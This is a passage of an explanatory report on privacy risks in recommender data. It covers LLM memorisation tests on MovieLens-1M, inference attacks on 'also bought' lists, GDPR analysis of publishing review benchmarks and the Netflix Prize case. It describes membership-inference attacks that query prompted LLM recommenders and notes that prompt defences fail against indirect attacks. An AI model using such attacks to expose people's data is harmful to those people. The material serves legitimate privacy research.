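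Recommenders can leak customer data that isn't stored in a model's weights. Some companies put customers' histories in the prompt, the instructions and examples that a model receives with each request, and the model's answers can reveal its contents. Even if a recommender never shows anyone's history, it publishes results computed from those histories, such as a list of products that customers also bought, and changes in that list can expose a single purchase.

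### Asking models for rows of MovieLens-1M

Di Palma and colleagues tested whether nine language models had memorised MovieLens-1M. They used a separate definition for each of its three files:

- A model has memorised an item if it can produce the film's details from the film's number.
- It has memorised a user if it can produce the person's gender, age band, occupation and ZIP code from the user number.
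- It has memorised an interaction if it can produce the next film and rating from the user number and the person's earlier interactions.

The actual tests asked for slightly less. A film counted if the model gave the right title, and an interaction counted if it gave the right film number, without the rating. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples first, and then calculated

coverage = rows reproduced / all rows in the file.

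| Model | Films | Interactions | User profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.76% | 9.37% | 16.52% |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 60.47% | 8.92% | 17.38% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 15.09% | 8.32% | 15.30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.47% | 7.17% | 13.34% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8.01% | 6.83% | 15.81% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 7.65% | 2.08% | 5.84% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.71% | 3.82% | 13.59% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.68% | 6.22% | 13.26% |
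| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.93% | 6.49% | 10.98% |

GPT-4o reproduced 89% of MovieLens's list entries for the most popular fifth of films and 64% for the least popular fifth. It must have seen the list somewhere, because MovieLens chose the film numbers and a model can't work them out from general knowledge of cinema. But the list describes only films, and a model could have learned it from a programming tutorial without ever seeing the ratings.

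The other two columns would matter much more for privacy. Taken literally, they mean that GPT-4o reproduced the full profiles of about 998 people and about 94,000 of their interactions.

### Why the user scores look too high

The smallest model, with one billion parameters, produced only 75 of the 3,883 film titles but supposedly produced 663 of the 6,040 user profiles. One would expect the reverse, because film titles appear all over the web, while the link between a user number and a ZIP code appears only in copies of the dataset. The user scores also barely depend on the model. Film coverage ranges from 2% to 81% across the nine models, but eight of them score between 11% and 17% on users. The exception is a large model that scored lower than the smallest one.

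Guessing can't explain these scores if the model had to get every field right, because it would have to guess the ZIP code as well as the gender, age band and occupation. Copying the solved examples doesn't explain much either. It would reproduce only the few users they describe, unless the examples sometimes included the row that the model had to produce.

The scoring may be the problem. Di Palma and colleagues write that they counted exact matches, but the documentation for their code, sisinflab's *LLM-MemoryInspector*, describes comparing answers with the data "using similarity metrics". User profiles are short strings in a fixed format, so two unrelated profiles can score as similar, whereas two film titles usually don't. If near matches counted, even a tiny model could do well on users and badly on films. This would fit the pattern in the table, but the documentation doesn't prove that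 near matches were counted.

The interaction scores have a similar weakness. MovieLens-1M contains ratings for about 4.3% of all possible user-film pairs. If any film the user had rated counted as correct, random guessing would score about 4%, and guessing popular films would score more. If only the next film counted, random guessing would score about 0.03%. The description of the test is consistent with either scoring rule.

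To help settle both questions, the researchers could shuffle the profiles among the user numbers and score the same answers against the shuffled file. A model that had memorised the users would then score far lower, while one producing typical profiles would score about the same.

### Two stricter tests

He, Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested for memorised histories in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Learning Recommendation*. They gave each model all of a user's history except the last interaction and asked for the missing one. On MovieLens-1M, the success rate was 0.03% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.18% for Mistral and 0.22% for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They found no measurable recall on Amazon books and beauty products.

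The Llama result matches the rate expected from picking films at random. Even the higher rates don't prove memorisation, because a model that has learned patterns in people's tastes will sometimes predict the next film correctly.

Di Palma and colleagues reported 3.82% for a Llama model of the same size, more than a hundred times as much. Part of the gap may come from what each team counted. He and colleagues asked for one particular film per user, given nearly the whole history, while Di Palma and colleagues tried to cover all million rows using a few examples. A model might also have stored some rows without being able to produce the last one. But a model that had stored thousands of people's interactions should have done better than chance when given almost the entire history.

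Some of the original researchers returned to the problem with new colleagues in *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026). They used software to write and improve the questions, required exact matches, and tested Llama models with one and three billion parameters.

| | Llama 1B, earlier test | Llama 1B, new test | Llama 3B, earlier test | Llama 3B, new test |
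|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 1.93% | 18.1% | 2.68% | 26% |
| User profiles | 10.98% | below 0.1% | 13.26% | below 0.1% |
| Interactions | 6.49% | below 0.1% | 6.22% | below 0.1% |

With better questions, the models produced about ten times as many films but almost no users. Colacicco and colleagues suggest that models handle user data badly because they split long numbers into meaningless fragments. That may be true, but it would have lowered the results of the earlier test too, so it doesn't explain how the same models could have produced more than a tenth of the profiles then.

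They also tested whether the models' internal activity differed between real rows and invented ones. This test separated real from invented film titles with 92% to 94% accuracy, but for users and ratings the accuracy was 51% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even the film result may show only that the models recognise real films, which they could do without having been trained on MovieLens.

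For the small models that both teams tested, the evidence therefore supports memorisation of the film list, but not of large numbers of users. Nobody has published a similar correction for GPT-4o, whose user score is just as doubtful. All nine models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier, so little can be inferred from the table about what the much larger models of 2026 have memorised.

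None of these tests covered review text, which may be a bigger risk. Language models reproduce ordinary sentences more easily than strings of numbers. They are also more likely to memorise text that appears many times, and the raw Amazon files contain many duplicate reviews.

### Contaminated tests

Memorisation can invalidate a benchmark even when it harms nobody whose data is in it. If the hidden films were already in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score no longer measures how well it would recommend films to a new customer.

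Di Palma and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by hiding a fifth of the ratings and asking the models for recommendations. For 28% of users, GPT-4o's top suggestion was one of their hidden films, compared with 4% for the best conventional method. They note that models that had memorised more also tended to recommend better than others in the same family.

Llama-3.3 70B is an exception in their figures. It reproduced less of the dataset than Llama-3.1 70B and Llama-3.1 405B in all three columns, but its top suggestion was right for 23% of users, against 13% and 20% for the other two. Larger and newer models also know more about films and follow instructions better, so their higher scores don't necessarily come from memorised answers.

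Researchers can separate these explanations by contaminating a model on purpose. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a tenth of the data from a benchmark and then built recommenders on top of it. On MovieLens-1M, the AUC of three recommenders rose by 14% to 25%. When they added six times as much data from unrelated sites, some scores rose and others fell, which changed the ranking of the methods.

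These results need checking before anyone relies on their size. In the main table, four of the 14 combinations of method and dataset have the same score, 0.7823, which would be very unlikely in separate experiments. Zhang and colleagues also didn't include a comparison model trained on film ratings from outside the benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from learning about film ratings in general, which is a legitimate way for a recommender to improve.

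Testing on histories that no model has seen would avoid contamination, but it means collecting more people's personal records and keeping them out of public view.

### What a recalled row adds for the person in it

Anyone can download MovieLens-1M, so a model that reproduces a row from it reveals nothing secret, and the row doesn't name the user. An attacker trying to identify someone would do much better with the dataset itself, which is complete and accurate, than with a model that gets most rows wrong.

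A model's ability to recall rows still adds some risk. A publisher can withdraw a dataset or limit it to approved researchers, but this doesn't remove rows from models already trained on it, which makes erasure harder. A model can also output a row to someone who has never heard of the dataset and might combine it with other information in the same conversation. Whether such a model itself counts as personal data is a question for European law.

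Wrong answers can do harm too. Colacicco and colleagues found that models often made up plausible numbers when asked about users. A reader who mistook an invented profile for a real one could draw false conclusions about someone.

The danger is much greater when the training data was never public. A shop that trains a model on its customers' private purchases could expose facts that an outsider has no other way to learn. The MovieLens experiments are useful partly because they study this risk using data that is already public. The low recall in the stricter tests is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't prove that a shop's model would be safe. A shop would normally train its model directly on the histories, perhaps several times over, while a general language model may have been trained on MovieLens only incidentally.

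In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied models trained directly on histories of Amazon reviews for sports goods, toys and beauty products. They looked at steps from one product to the next, such as from football boots to socks. The language model Qwen-3.5-4B based more of its recommendations on steps it had seen in training than did TIGER, a recommender that doesn't start from a trained language model. Making the models larger didn't consistently increase this tendency, but starting from random weights instead of a trained language model reduced it.

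Most of these steps reveal nothing about an individual, because many shoppers take them, and repeating them is much of what a recommender is supposed to do. But a rare step might reveal what one person did. If user 5520, the invented Amazon reviewer, was the only person in the data who went from an adult bed rail to a guide to divorce, a model that recommends the guide to people with bed rails is repeating what she did. The person receiving the recommendation wouldn't know this, but someone who knew about her bed rail might suspect that the recommendation came from her record. Kim and colleagues measured recommendation quality and did not test whether anyone could recover such steps.

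### Histories placed in prompts

Membership inference tests whether a developer used a given person's data to train or prompt a model. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent studies found it only marginally better than guessing when applied to the training data of large language models.

Prompts are much easier to attack, because a prompt may describe only a few people and the model processes all of it before every answer. For example, a shop that wants a language model to recommend products might give it five real customers' purchases and the shop's recommendations to each, then ask for recommendations for a sixth. In a study by He and colleagues, the assumed attacker can talk to such a system and already knows a target's history, but doesn't know whether the target is one of the examples.

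They tested this with MovieLens-1M and Amazon data on books and beauty products. In each of 100 trials, they put randomly chosen users in the prompt, then ran the attack on one of them and on one person who wasn't there. They reported the result as

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5),

so guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%.

In an early version of the work, asking the model whether it had seen the user had an advantage above 95% against most of the models, meaning the answer was right at least 97.5% of the time. A less direct attack gave the system an altered copy of the user's history and checked how much the recommendations changed. They tended to change less if the original history was in the prompt. This attack had an advantage of about 60%, or 80% accuracy.

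A later version also tested defences. Instructions in the prompt made direct questions almost useless as an attack, but they did not reliably stop the roundabout attack or one that looked for signs of memorised items. Filtering the system's output helped in some cases, particularly for beauty products. Newer models, including Llama 4, seemed more vulnerable than older ones.

A successful attack reveals only that the shop used the person as an example, since the attacker already knew the person's history. This hardly matters for film ratings, but it would if a pharmacy picked its examples from customers with a particular illness. It would be much more serious if the system repeated purchases the attacker didn't know about, which the reported success rates don't measure. Shops can avoid most of this risk by using invented customers as examples and showing the model only the history of the customer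 it is serving.

Attacks on older recommenders instead compare a person's history with their recommendations, because the two tend to resemble each other closely when the history was in the training data. A version tested by He et al. compared item descriptions, but it failed because the recommendations were equally similar to people's histories whether or not those people were in the prompt.

### Purchases inferred from "related items" lists

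An attacker may not need a language model or access to any individual record. In *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues inferred people's activity from public lists such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought".

The attacker starts with a few purchases he knows about. User 5520's former husband, for example, knows that she bought a Polish–English picture book and an adult bed rail. He watches the lists of related products for both. If a guide to divorce enters or climbs both lists at about the same time, one of the few people who own both products has probably just bought the guide. The method works best when the known products are obscure, because one more purchase barely affects the list for a bestseller.

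The clearest test used LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books. The researchers chose three very active users, assumed that an attacker knew 200 books in each collection, and watched the site's recommendation lists for four months. They could make 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy, or six with 90% accuracy. Many of the errors came from public libraries that had accounts on the site and owned nearly everything the target did.

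The researchers also built a simulated shop from the Netflix Prize ratings of 10,000 people. For users with at least 100 ratings known to the attacker, they correctly inferred 4.5% of a month's new ratings, and 90% of their inferences were right. An ordinary recommender would have ranked the typical inferred film below thousandth place for that user. The attack could find such films because it detects traces of what the user did, rather than predicting from what similar people do.

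The Amazon test is the weakest, because the researchers had no purchase records to check against. They followed more than 500 active reviewers for a month, using each person's public reviews as the known purchases. Only 787 of their 290,182 inferences had support from at least five lists. They describe three inferences that seem correct, since the customer later reviewed the product, but three chosen successes aren't enough to estimate how often the method failed.

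A published review dataset would supply the starting knowledge for this attack, since it lists known purchases for millions of people in a form that is easier to use than the reviews Calandrino and colleagues had to collect. The attacker would still have to watch the live lists, and could learn only about purchases made during that time. Sites can make the attack harder by updating the lists less often. The music site Last.fm updated its lists only once during the experiment, which mixed each person's listening with four months of everyone else's. For one user, the researchers could reach 70% accuracy on only about ten songs.

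## European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law and has applied since May 2018. It governs how organisations handle personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. In a hypothetical example, a lab at a public university in an EU country downloads a crawled review dataset with the same fields as Amazon Reviews 2023, which has user codes but no display names. The lab trains a recommender on everyone with at least five reviews, then posts its training and test files online, including the review text, so that others can repeat the experiment. The files include user 5520 and her eight reviews.

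The GDPR applies to the lab because the university is in the EU, regardless of where the reviewers live. It may not apply to the American laboratory that crawled the reviews.

The regulation and the judgments of the EU's Court of Justice bind the lab. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, show how regulators are likely to read the law. Courts can disagree with these guidelines, and several of the most relevant ones are still drafts. No European court appears to have ruled on a recommender benchmark, so any answer about the lab is a prediction from these rules.

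### Whether coded reviews are personal data

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice held that people's written comments relate to them because they express personal opinions, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). The ruling largely defeats the argument that a review of a blender is information only about the blender.

Whether anyone can identify the reviewer is harder to determine. Under the GDPR, the answer depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Data can count as anonymous even if some risk of identification remains. The Court of Justice disregards a method of identification if the law prohibits it or if it would take so much effort that the real risk is insignificant.

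Identifying user 5520 may take very little effort. If her reviews are still on the shop's website, anyone who finds one there can see her display name beside the same text. Files with review text are therefore very probably personal data.

A version with only products, stars and dates is a closer case. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, propose three criteria:

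- No Record Isolation: no combination of values belongs to only one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail one, the publisher has to examine whether that failure could let someone identify a person. Purchase histories nearly always fail the first criterion, because the data are so sparse that most histories are unique. They may well fail the second too, since a reviewer's public profile can show the same products and dates. Adding errors to the file may not help much, and the EDPB cites Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix attack on this point.

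The draft also makes it hard to argue that nobody would bother to identify the people in a dataset. The EDPB lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among those who might identify someone, and it cautions against relying on their lack of motivation. It also expects AI agents to make identification even cheaper. Lermen and colleagues' test, which cost a few dollars per person, is consistent with this.

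Many reviewers in the file have written too little for anyone to realistically identify them, but that does not make the dataset as a whole anonymous. In the EDPB's view, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, and otherwise the GDPR covers all of it unless the publisher handles the safe records separately.

A lab cannot assume that an anonymisation method regulators accept for one dataset will work for another. The EU plans to make Google anonymise search queries and clicks and share them with rival search engines. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, warned that the proposed anonymisation measures might not be enough in other circumstances.

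The EDPB took comments on the anonymisation draft until 30 October 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

### Codes in a recipient's hands

EDPS v SRB is the lab's best authority for treating the file as anonymous. While considering whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked them for comments. It passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. It had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that this broke the rules. A lower court annulled that finding, but the Court of Justice of the EU set the lower court's judgment aside, as it announced in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025).

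Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that, under the judgment, whether pseudonymised data are personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify anyone. The same file can therefore be personal data for the organisation that holds the key and anonymous for one that doesn't. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the Court judged that duty from the SRB's position when it collected the comments. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* describes as very closely modelled on the GDPR.

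Like Deloitte, the lab has only codes. But the SRB kept the names in its own systems, while the lab can match its codes to display names on the shop's public website. The GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation requires the identifying information to be kept separate and protected, so a crawl of public pages may not meet it.

Posting the files weakens the comparison further. The EDPB reads the judgment to mean that data are personal for a sender who is reasonably likely to pass them to someone able to identify the people in them. Anyone can download the lab's files, including user 5520's former husband. In an earlier case about an EU press release, the Court considered whether investigative journalists could identify the person it described, because the release was meant for journalists. Likewise, even the best-informed readers of a public benchmark must be unable to identify the people in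 it. A lab that kept a file without text on a server with restricted access would have a much better argument.

The SRB's duty to inform matters most when companies release data. A European shop that gave researchers its customers' purchase histories would have to tell the customers about the recipients, even if the researchers could not identify any of the customers.

### The proposal to change the definition

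In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Information about a person would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify them, and it would not become so merely because a later recipient could identify them. The rule on later recipients would have removed much of the difficulty with posting the files, but the lab would still have had to show that it could not identify reviewers from their text.

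The EDPB and the Supervisor opposed the change, arguing that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported.

National governments also rejected the proposed change to the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU announced their joint position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the current definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. In the middle of the year, the Council circulated a draft with a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to others, the issue that matters most for a public benchmark (Council of the EU, 2026).

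The European Parliament had not settled its position by late October, and Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, dated 27 November, described the negotiations as upcoming. In the spring, Hogan Lovells' *EDPB Guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research* (2026) gave February 2027 as the earliest likely date for a vote. The existing definition therefore remains in force. The Council's opposition makes the Commission's version unlikely to pass unchanged, though Parliament could revive parts of it.

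### A legal basis for training and for posting

If the files are personal data, the lab needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is one of them, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the lab doesn't have it. Reviewers who accepted a shop's terms did not consent to the later use of their data by a university they had never heard of.

Researchers who recruit volunteers have more options for obtaining consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) allow "broad consent" to an area of research when the specific projects are not yet known, as long as researchers add safeguards. They also allow "dynamic consent", in which researchers ask volunteers again as they define each new project. The guidelines are a consultation draft dated 15 April 2026. Comments closed on 25 June, and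 no final version appears to have been published.

Hogan Lovells explains that consent to "scientific research purposes" would be too vague, while consent to a field such as cancer research could be specific enough. A European regulator might object to the "future unspecified use" that the University of Waterloo's MovieLens volunteers agreed to, although the university's restrictions on who may have the data would help its case.

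A public university can usually rely on the basis for tasks in the public interest if national law gives it the job of doing research. A private institute would more often rely on legitimate interests, which public authorities can't use for their official tasks. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which the Board adopted in final form on 10 November, set out three conditions for relying on legitimate interests. The organisation must have a legitimate interest and need the personal data to pursue it, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh that interest.

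The lab has to show that its processing is necessary under either legal basis. Many methods of training a recommender require linked histories, but posting those histories again may not be necessary. The usual test always holds back the last two items of each history, so the lab could instead publish a short program that rebuilds the splits from the original download. This works less well for random splits, which need a list of the selected rows, and it fails if the original file changes or disappears.

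The closest example in the EDPB's draft research guidelines also supports training on a dataset more than publishing it. In the example, a private institute collects public social media posts to study how people write a dialect. The EDPB accepts that the institute can rely on legitimate interests after it analyses the risks and adds safeguards. However, the institute only studies the posts and uses them to build an app, and doesn't offer them for public download.

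The lab also needs its own legal basis and can't rely on that of whoever crawled the reviews. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which someone first collected the data, but this only lets the lab skip the usual test of whether a new purpose fits the old one.

### What counts as research

That presumption, longer storage and several exceptions to people's rights apply only to scientific research, a term the GDPR doesn't define. The EDPB proposes six factors for identifying it. Work that meets all six would count as scientific research unless something else indicates that it isn't.

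| Factor | How the invented lab does |
|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Well, if it states a question and a plan before running the tests |
| Ethical standards | Doubtful, if nobody outside the team has considered the risk to reviewers |
| Verifiable and open results | Well, and posting the files helps others to check them |
| Independence and qualifications | Well, since trained researchers choose their own questions |
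| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Fairly well, though shops may gain more than their customers |
| Potential to add to scientific knowledge | Depends on whether the paper does more than raise a score slightly |

If the lab falls short on one factor, its work could still count as research, but the lab would have to justify calling it that. It is most likely to fall short on ethics, because ethics boards seldom review public datasets.

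The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that studies its online customers' purchases to plan its marketing, which it does not count as research. Some people who download the lab's files may be doing much the same. The lab's status as a research body does not extend to them, so they would have to meet the ordinary rules.

The draft allows databases that serve many future projects. In its example, a public agency holds pupils' records, and researchers apply with a detailed plan, work on the data remotely in a secure system, and can take away only totals. An open download page has none of these controls, so the example gives the lab little support.

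*What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) points out that the Digital Omnibus would give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research. Depending on the final wording, that definition could replace much of this six-factor test.

### Medicines, health and what reviewers made public

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal someone's health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sex life, among other things, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice reads this broadly. In 2022 it held that a spouse's name can count as such data, because readers may infer sexual orientation from it.

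In October 2024 the Court applied the same approach to shopping in Lindenapotheke. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued him for handling customers' health data without their explicit consent. The medicines were available only from pharmacies, but not all of them needed a prescription. The Court held that the customer's name, delivery address and choice of medicine were together health data, because the medicine was probably, though not certainly, for the customer. Its adviser, the Advocate General, had thought the orders revealed too little to count as health data, since people also buy such products for relatives or to keep in case they need them.

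The ruling covers orders for medicines by named customers. It would probably also cover a verified review of a medicine, which reveals much the same information once someone has identified the reviewer. It is less clear whether the ruling covers vitamins or walking frames. If any link to health were enough, a grocery list might be covered too, and the Court has not said how close the link must be.

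One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case about Meta, Facebook's parent company, the Court required a clear and deliberate choice to make the information available to everyone. Posting a signed review on a public page probably meets that test for the words of the review, but much less clearly for what a reader can infer by combining eight reviews. In another judgment, issued the same day as Lindenapotheke, the Court held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Meta to use other data about it.

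Applied to some of user 5520's reviews, the rules might work out as follows.

| Review | Sensitive under Article 9? | Did the person concerned make it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Prenatal vitamins | Probably, as a sign of pregnancy | She published the product, but perhaps not the pregnancy |
| Container for used needles | Probably, as a sign of treatment at home | Only if she explained why she needed it |
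| Polish–English picture book | Possibly, as a weak sign of ethnic origin | She published only the product |
| Bed rail for an adult | Yes, if someone can identify her father | He published nothing |
| Guide to divorce | No, although it is very private | The exception isn't needed |

The GDPR restricts the processing of health data but makes an exception for data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public" (Article 9(2)(e)). The exception clearly does not cover a daughter's review of a bed rail that describes her father's medical history, because he did not make that information public himself.

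The Court held in the Meta case that when an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition applies to the whole set if it contains at least one sensitive item. Leaving out the Health and Household category would help the lab, but a review of furniture or books could still mention the father's stroke.

Explicit consent is another exception, but the lab can't get it from everyone whose reviews it crawls. Article 9 also allows research under EU or national law, so the rules differ by country. Germany's federal data protection act, which covers private institutes but usually not state universities, lets researchers use sensitive data without consent if their interest considerably outweighs the person's. The same section lets them publish personal data only with consent, or when they can't otherwise present findings about contemporary history.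 A review benchmark would meet neither condition. In a country with rules like these, a lab might be allowed to train on the dataset but not to publish it.

### Telling millions of people

Under Article 14, an organisation that obtains someone's personal data from a source other than that person must tell them, normally within a month, who it is, what it is doing with the data and why, where the data came from and what rights they have.

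The lab has no addresses for the reviewers, and the GDPR doesn't require organisations to identify people just to comply with it. Article 14 excuses individual notice when it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and it mentions research in particular. With up to 54.5 million people in the source file, the lab has a strong case for this exemption.

A lab that relies on the exception must still take other steps to protect people, including making the information public. At a minimum, it could put a notice on its download page that lists the source, the fields, the purpose and how to object. Few shoppers would see it. A notice on the shop's own review pages would reach far more of them, but only the shop could post one.

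The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) take a similar position on individual notice. They are also a draft. They cover only private organisations that collect data to train generative AI, so they apply to the lab only by analogy.

### Keeping less, and removing people who ask

The GDPR requires data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose needs. Article 89 makes this stricter for research by requiring researchers to use data that no longer identify anyone if they can reach their goal that way. The next best choice is pseudonymised data.

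A lab testing a method that uses only the order of purchases doesn't need review text, photos or times to the second. It could replace each date with a position from one to eight. The text is harder to remove for methods that use reviews. Given Han and colleagues' results on Amazon data, a lab should also check whether shorter histories would be enough.

Researchers may keep personal data longer than other organisations, but they need a reason. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft research guidelines, a lab could not justify storing data by citing research in general. It would have to name an area of research, explain what it expects to do there, and regularly review whether it still needs the data. "Testing recommenders" might be specific enough. Once a lab has shared the data with other labs, it can review only its own copy.

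Suppose user 5520 finds the dataset and asks the lab to remove her data. The lab may reply that it doesn't know which history is hers. She can then identify it, for instance by pointing to her public profile, and the lab has to deal with the request.

Article 17 gives her a right to erasure only on certain grounds, such as that the lab used her data unlawfully or that she has successfully objected to its use. A public university can refuse an objection to research if using her data is necessary for a task in the public interest. This is easier to show for the training data than for files the lab didn't need to post.

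Even if she had a valid ground for erasure, the lab could keep her data if erasing them would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one person would hardly ever do that. In a test set of 52,361 users, the size of the filtered Amazon beauty data, removing one user changes Recall@10 by at most about 0.002 percentage points if the model stays the same, and papers usually report that score to the nearest 0.01. The lab would have a better argument against removing thousands of people at once or changing a test file in the middle of a competition, though numbered releases would answer the second objection.

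Because the lab made the data public, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other organisations using the data that she wants the copies erased. If the lab never recorded who downloaded the files, it may only be able to post a notice on the download page.

### Whether the trained recommender is personal data too

Deleting the files would not settle whether the recommender trained on them contains personal data. Regulators have disagreed about this question for other models. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data. The EDPB took a more cautious view that December in Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's regulator had requested. The opinion is final but doesn't bind courts.

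The European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must pose only an insignificant risk that someone could extract training data about a person directly from it, and only an insignificant risk that someone could obtain such data through ordinary queries, even by accident. As with the dataset, both risks are assessed by considering the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators would look at how the developer chose and reduced the training data, how it trained the model, and whether it tested the model against known attacks and recorded the results.

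Whether a recommender model is anonymous depends largely on its design. Many older recommenders learn a separate list of numbers for each user that summarises that person's tastes. If the lab publishes a model with an entry for user 5520 under her old code, it has published another record about her. SASRec and similar models instead store numbers for products and infer a user's tastes from the history they receive. These models are more likely to be anonymous, though they can still memorise rare sequences.

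The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines suggest checking this by comparing what someone can infer from data produced with a person's record and from data produced without it. The lab could train its recommender twice, once with user 5520 and once without her. If the model recommends a guide to divorce after an adult bed rail only when her history was in the training data, the recommendation comes from her history. If it does so both times, the recommendation reflects what shoppers do in general. The lab could not repeat this for millions of people, but it could test a sample of the most unusual histories, where the risk is highest.

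Whether the model is anonymous also matters if the lab had no right to train on the reviews. Under Opinion 28/2024, the GDPR does not apply to the later use of a truly anonymous model, so the unlawful training does not make that use unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, a regulator could order the lab to delete the model as well as the files.

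## United States law and the Netflix case

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of records, such as medical files and video rentals, and about twenty states have broader laws. The legal options of someone who objects to being in a benchmark therefore depend on what kind of record it contains and who released it. The Netflix Prize, for example, led to both a lawsuit and a federal inquiry.

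### The second contest

Netflix announced a second contest in August 2009, more than a year after Narayanan and Shmatikov had published their attack on the first dataset. Contestants had first predicted the tastes of people who had rated many films, but the new contest covered members who had rated few or none, so contestants needed other facts about them. Netflix said in a press release that the new data would include renters' ages, genders, ZIP codes and previously chosen films, but still called the data anonymous.

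Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder* warned that researchers could link many of these records to people using databases that list sex, ZIP code and age. It added that the release might violate the Video Privacy Protection Act, under which a court can award each customer at least $2,500.

Four subscribers filed Doe v. Netflix in a federal court in California on 17 December 2009, challenging the first data release and asking the court to stop the second. According to Courthouse News Service's *Class Accuses Netflix of Willful Data Breach*, the complaint argued that film records can reveal a person's sexuality, religion, politics, or struggles with domestic violence, adultery or alcoholism. The lead plaintiff, a lesbian mother, sued as Jane Doe because she did not want her interest in gay and lesbian films made public.

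Proskauer's *Netflix Sued for Largest Voluntary Privacy Breach to Date* (2009) quotes a plaintiff as fearing for her livelihood and her children's ability to live in peace. She alleged in her complaint that the disclosure "has and/or will" identify her sexual orientation or let others infer it, wording that makes it unclear whether anyone had already found her in the file.

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Video Privacy Protection Act, accusing Netflix of disclosing their records and failing to destroy old ones. They also brought several claims under state law, including one for public disclosure of private facts. They sought at least $2,500 for each class member, which would have come to about $1.2 billion for all 480,189 subscribers in the dataset.

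### The inquiry and the settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had contacted Netflix two months before the lawsuit. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In the letter that closed the inquiry, Mithal (2010), an official in the FTC's privacy division, explained that staff worried that someone might re-identify the customers and that the release might conflict with what Netflix had told customers about disclosing their information.

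Netflix agreed to suspend the contest. It also promised to give any future dataset only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use, to add safeguards against re-identification, and to talk to FTC staff first.

The letter is dated 12 March 2010. On the same day, Hunt (2010), the company's chief product officer, announced in *Netflix Prize Update* that Netflix had settled the lawsuit and dropped the sequel. He said both agreements set "certain parameters" for Netflix's use of data in future research. Neither document mentions withdrawing the first dataset, which thousands of contestants already had.

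In a 2010 open letter to Netflix, Narayanan and Shmatikov called the contest's cancellation a sad day. They said they had expected any second release to use data from customers who opted in or to include some form of privacy protection.

Because the case settled, no court decided whether the first release was lawful. The FTC didn't decide either. Mithal's letter states that neither opening nor closing the investigation was a finding on whether a violation had occurred.

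### Films, but not vitamins

Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988 because a shop clerk had given a reporter a list of 146 films rented by Robert Bork, a judge whom President Reagan had nominated to the Supreme Court (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*).

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Wrongful disclosure of video tape rental or sale records*, makes a company liable if it meets all of these conditions:

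- It rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials".
- It knowingly discloses information about someone who rents, buys or subscribes to its goods or services.
- The information identifies that person as having requested or obtained specific videos.

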